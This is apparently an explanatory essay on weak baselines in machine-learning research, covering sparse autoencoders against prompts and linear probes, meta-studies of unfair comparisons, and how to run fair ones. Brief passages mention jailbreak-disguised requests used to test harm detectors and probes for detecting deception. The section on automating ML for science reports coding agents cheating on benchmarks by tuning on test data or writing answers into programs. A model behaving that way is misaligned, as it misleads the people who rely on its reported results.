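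A high pass@k could also reflect poor formatting. Suppose a model can solve every problem but the grading program can read only 30% of its answers. Its score on one attempt is 30%, while its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Almost any training that makes its answers easier to read will then look effective. This may explain some of the gains on Operation, since format rewards alone raised Qwen's score there by 10 points.

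Formatting can't easily explain the gains on SynLogic. Rewarding the format did not change either model's score, while rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's by 41 points and Llama's by 20. Both models were trained on easier puzzles from the same collection, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of reasoning. However, Qwen also improved from 8.0% to 46.4% on a separate set of logic problems, where neither random rewards nor a single example produced any gain.

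## Sparse autoencoders: interpretability tools against prompts and linear probes

Better prompts could account for much of the apparent benefit of training language models to reason. Prompts have also been hard to beat in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. From 2023, many researchers in this field worked on sparse autoencoders, hoping to read a model's concepts directly and control them. In early 2025, several groups compared these tools with prompts and simple linear classifiers. The simple methods usually performed better, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research priorities.

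### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by watching one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token:

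features: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, and the Ws and bs are learned numbers. In a common design, σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

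Training needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Afterwards, another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature, such as "mentions of living rooms".

Researchers can then detect a concept by checking how active the matching feature is. They can also steer the model towards the concept by adding a multiple of the feature's column in W_dec to the activations while the model generates text. Anthropic used one such feature to make a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

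### Three simple rivals

Somebody who already knows which concept they want can collect texts with and without it and skip the SAE. The simplest method is to average the activations of each group and subtract:

w = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Suppose a layer produced only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for texts about dogs and (1, 2) for other texts. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes w = (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. A new text's score is the dot product of its activations with w. Activations of (4, 7) score 4 and activations of (2, 9) score 2, so the first text is more likely to be about dogs. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of w to its activations. Adding 3w turns (2, 9) into (5, 9).

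A linear probe also scores a text with a weighted sum of its activations, but it uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups. Those weights can work poorly for steering, because some of them may only cancel out unrelated signals that would otherwise make the classifier less accurate.

The third rival is a prompt. One can simply ask a language model whether a text mentions dogs, or tell it to mention them.

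### AxBench: 500 concepts at a time

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 and 9 billion weights. They tested two layers of each model and took 500 concepts for each layer from the published descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the model under test wrote the other half.

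They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

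Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. This matters because a model steered too strongly towards a concept may just repeat one word. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

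| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The difference of means also steered better than the SAE, but both scored too low to be much use in practice. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

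The SAE's poor detection score mostly reflects poor feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled texts to pick the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions partly explain the low score. But anyone with labelled texts could also use a linear probe, so selecting features this way gives up the SAE's main advantage of not needing labels.

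The word-count method nearly matched the repaired SAE without using the model's internals, which is a reason to be cautious about the test. Many of the concepts must be easy to detect from vocabulary. A classifier may also have learned to recognise which model wrote a text, because different models wrote the two halves of the training texts.

### An advantage that came from reading more tokens

Detecting concepts from poor data might be a better test of SAEs. If a few features match human concepts, a classifier that uses only those features should be less likely to fit noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy.

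Their baselines were logistic regression, nearest neighbours and three other standard classifiers, each with ten hyperparameter settings. For the SAE, they took the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and keeps the best one, and compared the test scores with and without SAEs among the options.

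With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without the option. SAEs also gave no meaningful benefit when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. With randomly flipped labels, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression. SAEs often generalised worse to altered data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones.

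Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own classifiers used only the activations at the last token of each text, while Anthropic's used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, SAEs won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

The baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had used all the tokens, taking the highest value of each activation, just as Anthropic did for each feature. But a single activation rarely has a meaning of its own, and its highest value is a poor input for a classifier. Using the same procedure for both methods therefore put the baseline at a disadvantage, as a shared embedding size did to one of the methods in the recommender comparison.

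Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, and q and v are learned. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. With this baseline included, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Only a few datasets account for the change. Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

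The same thing happened when they used SAEs to find faults in data. One feature led them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct, and another showed that human and AI texts in a second dataset tended to end with different characters. Ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both faults. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they had found a strong baseline. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

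Kantamneni and colleagues used fewer kinds of classifier for the SAEs than for the baselines, and they accept that more work on the SAEs might change the result. They ask only that researchers put equal effort into the baselines.

### How the results changed a team's priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a test on a safety-relevant task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test data included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

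A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds of data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they generalised clearly worse than the probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new kinds. The SAEs did help with cleaning the data, for example by showing that only the harmless examples contained questions. The cleaning made the linear probe's task fairer and probably improved its result, although Smith and colleagues think simpler methods might have found the same faults.

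The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and to explore other directions, including comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Besides their own experiment, the DeepMind researchers cited as reasons AxBench, the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues, failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs, and known defects in the features. These sources are not all independent, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the 113-task study. AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford.

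Weak baselines can misdirect research, which does more harm than a wrong ranking. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which doesn't show whether they are useful for other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in detection from older to newer designs. An early comparison with a linear probe, which takes little compute to train, could have shown much sooner that better reconstruction wasn't leading to better detection.

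In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a further move towards judging methods on measurable tasks that stand in for important safety problems.

### Were these the wrong tests?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the baseline. The experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. If it doesn't, the result is evidence against one use of interpretability, but only weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied if the SAEs had come close, and that the size of the gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts.

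In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that all the negative results come from tasks where the concept is named in advance. SAEs are at a disadvantage on these tasks because their features cannot contain more information about a text than the activations they come from, and because developers have already trained language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". SAEs should be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to suggest which concepts make people click on a headline or distinguish the two parties' speeches in Congress.

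This explains the pattern of results well, and a linear probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts by itself. But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Logistic regression could find the faults in the grammar and AI-text datasets, which was a kind of discovery. Marks mentioned another case, an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, where searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. Someone on the DeepMind side replied that it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques.

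Marks sees more promise in a third kind of task, in which the concept is known but nobody has data that isolate it. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender. If the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, a probe can't tell gender from profession, but a person could read descriptions of the SAE's features and switch off the features about gender. Marks and colleagues got this to work, but deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. This made the demonstration less impressive, though the argument could still hold for concepts that no list of words captures.

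### Better features narrow the gap

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text being read, while others make the model write about it, and few do both. To find the second kind, Arad et al. turn up a feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether words associated with that feature become more likely. This takes one run per feature and no labelled data.

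They then dropped features that scored below a threshold on this check. The table compares the steering scores on the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

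Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they selected anything. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came from rerunning the test, perhaps because the instructions differed or the language model's ratings were unstable. The other methods might also have scored differently in a rerun.

The scores for the selected features also cover fewer concepts than those for prompts and LoRA, which cover every concept. In a separate experiment, a threshold ten times lower than the one in the table already removed about 60% of features. If someone needs to steer towards a particular concept, its feature may be among those removed.

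Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench.

However, the LoRA result comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the tags seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than it had in AxBench, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen did show that SAEs nearly caught up with prompts at including the concept, which easier tags alone would not explain. SAEs still scored lower than prompting overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and as more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

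Other researchers are still improving how features are chosen for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and that adding similar features could help. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic presented early work in *Circuits Updates* on using features' connections to later parts of a model to predict which ones will steer it.

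The 2026 evidence on whether SAEs find real concepts is less encouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least on artificial data.

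Prompting is still the best method for steering a model towards a named concept, and a linear probe or a difference of means is still best for detecting one from labelled examples. Few studies have compared SAEs with good alternatives for discovering unknown concepts, so it is unclear whether they are the best tool for that task.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes for detecting deception can rely on spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. The choice of contrasting instructions used to create the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, so anyone comparing a probe with an SAE needs to tune that choice too.

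## How common weak comparisons are in published research

The cases so far cannot show how often published comparisons mislead, because people mostly write about the ones that turned out badly. Estimating a rate requires choosing a set of papers before checking them. Few studies have done this, and they measure rather different things.

### Thirty-six scientific models against one quick script

In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues reported on baselines that a language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote for 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had studied a new deep-learning method. The tasks ranged from predicting how well a chemical dissolves to predicting how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

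For each task, the language model received the training data and the test inputs but not the test answers. It wrote one program and could run it once, for at most 30 minutes, on four processor cores without a graphics card. It had no internet access or pretrained models. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and took the median score, so a single lucky attempt could not decide the result.

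They measured success with the skill formula, using the published model's score as the reference. Across the 36 tasks, the baseline recovered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the published model's gain over a trivial predictor. It matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks.

The 12 ties and wins are easier to interpret than the 95.5%, because the same skill can mean a large or small gap in error. For predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor has an error of 11.2 and the published model 0.254. A baseline with a skill of 0.95 would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the published model's. For predicting solubility, the trivial predictor has an error of 1.10 and the published model 0.95, so a baseline with the same skill would have an error less than 1% above the published model's. A chemist would consider the baseline a replacement for the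 published model on the solubility task, but hardly on the carbon chain task.

Many of the baselines were also not very simple, as the instructions asked only for a reasonable baseline. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. PyTorch, a package for building neural networks, was used in 47. A tie therefore shows that a low-effort model written in one go could do as well as the published one, but not that linear regression could.

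The other 23 of the 180 attempts crashed before making any predictions, and Ellington and colleagues left them out of the medians. Counting them as zero would lower the mean to 79.6% and leave the overall median unchanged. Nearly all were ordinary programming errors that a second run would probably have fixed, so leaving them out seems reasonable. But the crashes were spread unevenly across tasks. All six tasks with a median skill below 0.5 had at least one crash, and all six gave the language model raw sequences or atomic structures instead of a table of measurements.

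A more obvious worry is that the language model could often see the score it had to beat. The documentation it read in every attempt gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. However, the model could not work out individual test answers from that score, and with only one run it could not keep adjusting its program until it reached the target.

The language model's pretraining data may also have included the papers or their data. Ellington and colleagues partly addressed this by withholding information in a separate experiment on nine tasks. The median skill was 0.88 with the full paper and all the training data, 0.82 without the paper, and 0.17 without any training data. The baselines' skill evidently came mostly from the training data, but the experiment can't rule out that the model also used knowledge from pretraining about which methods tend to work.

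Practical instructions sometimes mattered more than the paper. The original documentation for predicting finger forces from muscle recordings specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The baseline's skill was 1.01 with that instruction and 0.15 in the nine-task experiment, which left it out.

The 36 tasks are not a random sample. Every task comes from a paper with public data, and Ellington and colleagues took the first set that covered enough fields and journals. The simple model tied or won on 12 of them, and if the sample were random, the true rate would probably be between 20% and 50%. The rate may be higher among papers without public data if researchers who share their data are more careful with their baselines, or lower if shared data is tidier and easier for a simple model.

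The 12 papers did not necessarily make unfair comparisons. Some may have reported a strong simple baseline, and a model can be worth publishing for reasons other than its accuracy. For 13 tasks, the study compared the baseline's score on one split of the data with a single published number, sometimes an average over several splits, so some narrow wins could reverse on other splits.

### Faster than which solver?

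Researchers have counted unfair comparisons in one field, machine learning for simulating fluids. Physicists describe moving air, water or plasma with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. A standard solver divides space into cells and time into short steps, then calculates an approximate solution. Smaller cells make the solution more accurate but the calculation slower. In two dimensions, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about eightfold.

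A neural network can learn from a solver's output and then produce solutions itself, usually faster but less accurately. Comparing its speed with that of the solver that produced the training data is unfair, because that solver was set to be very accurate and would also run much faster with larger cells. Even without a neural network, going from 256 cells per side to 64 cuts the solver's work by a factor of about 4³ = 64.

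McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison between a neural network and a standard solver. The two must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must use an efficient method for the equation. They looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver.

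Of those 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the conditions. About 40 compared methods with different accuracies, 25 used an inefficient solver, and a few did both. Only 14 clearly passed, and they tended to claim smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt.

They also reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger solver. The table gives six of the results.

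| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (the most cited paper) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (another paper) | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
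| One-dimensional Burgers' equation (another paper) | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The stronger solver beat machine learning in seven of the ten cases. The most cited paper timed its network at 0.005 seconds and a solver on a 256 × 256 grid at 2.2 seconds. McGreivy and Hakim got similar accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid from a different solver, which describes the flow inside each cell in more detail. The network was still seven times faster, but it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop.

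A speedup also leaves out the cost of creating the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many solutions somebody would need before the network saves any time overall. Their condition can be rearranged as

N = (time to create data + time to train) / (solver's time − network's time)

A weak baseline exaggerates a network's practical benefit as well as its speed. Suppose creating the data and training take 100 hours, and the network then needs 0.06 seconds per solution. The network is 1,000 times faster than a badly chosen solver that takes 60 seconds, and it makes up the 100 hours after about 6,000 solutions. It is 7 times faster than an equally accurate solver that takes 0.42 seconds, and it needs a million solutions to make up the same time.

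The 79% depends on the judgement of two specialists, and only one of them checked the accuracy condition for every paper. To guard against mistakes, they emailed each paper's authors. They received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. Seven replies agreed with them and six disagreed, and they then changed six of their 76 assessments. The ten reruns mostly covered well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where standard solvers are at their best. The results may not carry over to complicated shapes or to fields other than fluids. The search also ended more than three years ago.

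### Which results go unreported

A count like this covers only published comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim looked for missing negative results in two ways. They first read the abstracts of papers that cited a well-known article in the field. Of the 232 abstracts that described results as good or bad, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. This share of positive results is unusually high for any science, but researchers also use abstracts to promote their work, and they can report failures later in the paper.

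McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 papers that claimed a win with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method that is normally much slower than a standard solver. Speed or the computation required was mentioned in the abstracts of 61 of the 76 papers (80%) but only five of the 60 (8%), and only seven of the 60 mentioned it anywhere. They conclude that researchers highlight speed when their method is faster and leave it out when it is slower.

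The contrast between 80% and 8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a paper could enter the first group only if it compared speeds, and the second group had no such requirement. Of the seven papers in the second group that did report speed, five (71%) mentioned it in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. The better evidence is that 53 of the 60 papers never mentioned speed, although the researchers had used a standard solver to check the network's accuracy and must have noticed how much faster the solver was. But McGreivy and Hakim call the networks' slowness common knowledge, so some researchers may have seen no need to repeat it.

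### Papers that do not describe their tuning

In other fields, readers often cannot tell whether a baseline was weak, because papers leave out details of the tuning, as most of the recommender papers did. Of 64 papers on machine learning in three leading political science journals between 2016 and October 2021, only 13 (20%) reported both the final hyperparameters and how the researchers found them.

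| What the paper or its appendix reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Final hyperparameters and tuning | 13 |
| Final hyperparameters only | 15 |
| Tuning only | 2 |
| Neither | 34 |

A paper that reports its tuning poorly may still have tuned its models well, and some of the missing details may be in the published code, which the count did not include. But reviewers seldom read the code, so in most of these cases they approved a comparison without the information they needed to judge it.

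The omission can hide a large effect. One test compared four methods for finding reports of election violence in tweets. On the Venezuelan data, tuning any one of the four and leaving the others on default settings could make it look as good as the rest or better. The same had been true of the seven recommender models.

### A long history of the same complaint

Researchers in many parts of machine learning have found these faults independently. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that had examined how researchers in some area of the field test their models. Inadequate baselines were one of the recurring problems.

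Some of the examples closely resemble cases in earlier sections. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed up to 2019. On tabular medical records, logistic regression did about as well as deep recurrent networks. For several simulated robots, random search with a few small changes outperformed many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Researchers have found unequal tuning in several areas of machine learning. In metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together, several groups retested recent methods with the same underlying network and tuning budget. The best methods then differed only slightly in performance. Most of the apparent progress had come from using newer underlying networks and tuning the new method more. Retests of image generators and of networks for graph data gave similar results.

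An improvement can be real but attributed to the wrong cause. For example, PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, replaced an older one called TRPO. The PPO software also included several small refinements, such as rescaling the rewards, that were not part of the new algorithm. PPO beats TRPO when both have the refinements or neither does. But the refinements make a bigger difference than the change of algorithm, so TRPO with them beats PPO without them. Someone who compared the two programs as published would have attributed most of the improvement to the algorithm.

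We can't use the review to estimate how common weak comparisons are, because researchers wrote many of the papers in it after they had begun to suspect a problem. It does show that the problem occurs in more than one research community. It also shows that not every suspected fault matters. Researchers had long worried that reusing the same test sets for years would make scores meaningless, but checks on several famous benchmarks and more than 100 online competitions found little or no overfitting.

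### How much room published models leave

Tests of scientific benchmarks in 2026 had less discouraging results. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) took the best published model on each of 20 benchmarks, from carbon forecasting to mineral classification, and first checked that they could reproduce its score. Then they gave coding agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve it, using only training and validation data. In a pilot without this restriction, agents had cheated on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by tuning on test data or writing the final answers into the program.

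On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents improved on the published model, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Picking the best of four test scores favors lucky results, so the smallest gains may not be real. Claude Opus 4.6 alone had an average gain of 10.4%, but two benchmarks account for more than half of that. Its median gain was about 5.6%, and on two others it did slightly worse than the published model.

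Most published models therefore had some room for improvement, but not much. The agents found the gains mainly through routine work, and tuning hyperparameters was among their most common methods. Beating one of these published scores by 5% with a new design shows little, because 12 hours of routine adjustments to the old design might have done as much.

The two largest gains came from more than tuning. On a benchmark of Martian landscapes, Claude Opus replaced the published object detector with Faster R-CNN, an older design, and the score for finding volcanic cones rose from 16.5 to 30.4. On a benchmark of electricity networks, it added the evaluation measure to the training error and changed some hyperparameters.

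The selection probably makes the published models look better than average. Only 10 of the 497 papers in the main source of candidates, a 2025 conference track, passed the filters, which included reproducibility. But researchers who publish a benchmark mainly want to introduce the data, so they may have less reason to get the best performance from their models than researchers proposing a new model.

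### A clear win over linear models

Some complex models do beat simple baselines by a wide margin. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the firing of neurons in mouse brains. Each model uses how often the recorded neurons fired during the past half-second to forecast how many times they will fire in the next 50 milliseconds. The main comparison covers seven deep networks and 39 recordings with 27,212 neurons.

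| Method | Correlation (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, the best deep network | 0.500 | 0.283 |
| Spiking network, the worst deep network | 0.430 | 0.301 |
| Linear model using all neurons, tuned | 0.023 | 0.813 |
| Linear model using each neuron's own past | 0.001 | 0.253 |
| Mean baseline | 0.000 | 0.350 |
| Persistence | −0.003 | 0.260 |

Even the worst deep network scores far higher on correlation than every simple method, but persistence beats all seven networks on mean absolute error. The second result is due more to the measure than to the networks. Most neurons don't fire in a given 50 milliseconds, so a method can get a low absolute error by usually predicting zero, much as Finley's critics got a high accuracy by predicting "no tornado."

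The comparison could have been fairer to the linear model, though. Minnick and colleagues tried four strengths for the penalty on its weights, and the strongest worked best in 32 of the 39 recordings, so an even stronger penalty might have done better. The model also used about 7,000 inputs to predict each neuron. Another natural baseline would have first condensed these inputs into a few combined signals, as the linear model for gene perturbations did.

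The headline figures also exaggerate the gap, because they give more weight to neurons whose firing varies more. Without the weights, Mamba's average correlation is 0.167 and the tuned linear model's is 0.027, a ratio of about six instead of more than twenty. The networks' lead over this particular linear model still looks real, because the difference is large and the linear model was tuned on the same data that produced these scores, which should have helped it.

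### What is known about motives

The usual explanation for weak baselines is that researchers gain little from strengthening them. In the position paper *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) described a research culture that emphasises wins, usually by showing that a new method beats earlier ones on some benchmark. They thought experimental rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results. Lin, whose complaint about search engines appeared the same year, took up their argument and added that pressure to publish can put winning at odds with good science.

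McGreivy and Hakim make a similar argument about scientific machine learning. Careers and well-paid jobs depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful to science, so a negative result can weaken the case for a researcher's own field. They also give more innocent reasons. Machine-learning researchers often know little about standard solvers, and solver specialists rarely publish speed comparisons that others could use. Even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation.

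There is much less evidence for these explanations than for the faults themselves. The fluid study shows that most of the winning comparisons were unfair and that abstracts rarely report unfavorable results, but nobody in these studies asked researchers why they chose a baseline or watched them choose it. McGreivy and Hakim also write that weak baselines help a paper get accepted and cited, though their own list gives this only mixed support. Only one of the 17 most cited papers made a fair comparison, but only three of the 26 least cited did.

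Weak baselines can also become common without anybody favouring their own method. Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, and researchers tune both with the same limited care. Luck in the tuning makes each score vary independently, roughly along a bell curve with standard deviation s. If journals publish only the comparisons that the new method wins, then

average published lead = 2s / √π ≈ 1.13 × s

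With a standard deviation of 2 points, published new methods would lead by about 2.3 points on average, even though none of them is better. Half of that lead would come from baselines whose tuning happened to go badly, because the comparisons in which the baseline's tuning went well would go unpublished.

A second possible mechanism is ordinary human behaviour. A researcher whose new model loses will look for a bug or try more settings, while one whose new model wins is likely to stop and start writing. The new model then gets more tuning in the cases where it needs it. This seems plausible, but like the first mechanism, it is a conjecture. Testing it would require records of how many settings researchers tried for each method, in what order, and when they stopped. Few papers report even the number of settings.

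## How to run and report a fair comparison

Most of the faults in these cases arose because someone made a choice after seeing some results, or made it carefully for only one method. Researchers can avoid many of these faults by making the same choices for every method before the first training run.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a charity leaves microphones in a marsh and wants to know which one-minute recordings contain the call of a bittern, a wading bird. It has 6,000 labelled recordings, 60% of which contain no call. A volunteer has designed a new neural network and believes it is more accurate than the one the charity uses now.

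Before training anything, the volunteer writes down the measure (accuracy) and the three methods to compare against. The first is a trivial predictor that always predicts "no call" and is right 60% of the time. The second is a simple baseline, logistic regression on the loudness of 20 pitch bands. The third is the charity's current network, which is the best existing method.

Researchers who choose a baseline after running their experiments can choose one that makes their method look better, even by accident. Chen (2026) gives an example in *AutoTuneBench*, from a project in which language models try to speed up GPU programs. The best program was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the code the search started from. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much the search improved the code's speed.

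Next, the volunteer sets a tuning budget of five tries per method, which is far too few in practice but keeps the arithmetic short. The volunteer also sets the range of values to search for each method, which should include the values its inventors recommend. The plan should also cover what happens if the best value found is at the edge of its range, since a better one may lie just beyond. In that case, the volunteer will widen the range and give every method the same number of extra tries.

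The volunteer then divides the recordings into training, validation and test sets, keeping each night's recordings together. Otherwise a network could score well by recognising the sound of a particular night's rain. These are the validation accuracies from the first split, sorted from worst to best:

| Method | Accuracy of the five tries (%) |
|---|---|
| New network | 61, 70, 78, 86, 90 |
| Current network | 80, 82, 83, 84, 86 |
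| Logistic regression | 74, 76, 77, 78, 79 |

The new network leads by four points when each network gets five tries. It would have led by eight if the volunteer had tried the current network only with its published settings, which scored 82%.

Even those four points could be luck. A score depends on which recordings land in which set, the network's random starting weights, and which settings the search happens to try. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that all three markedly affect results. Ideally, repeated trials would vary all three, but Bouthillier and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive.

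The charity's networks are small enough that the volunteer can repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, on ten different splits. On each split, the volunteer runs each method's winning setting once on the test set. Both networks get the same recordings, so the effect of an unusually easy split mostly cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The new network's leads are 4, 3, −1, 5, 2, 1, 4, −2, 3 and 1 points, an average of 2.0. Their standard deviation is about 2.3, so the standard error of the average is 2.3 / √10, or about 0.7. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the ten splits reuse the same 6,000 recordings.

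| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Skill (perfect = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no call" | 60 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 0.45 |
| Current network, published settings | 81 | 0.53 |
| Current network, tuned | 84 | 0.60 |
| New network, tuned | 86 | 0.65 |

The new network is probably a little better than the current one. It scored five points higher than the current network did with published settings, but three of those points came from tuning.

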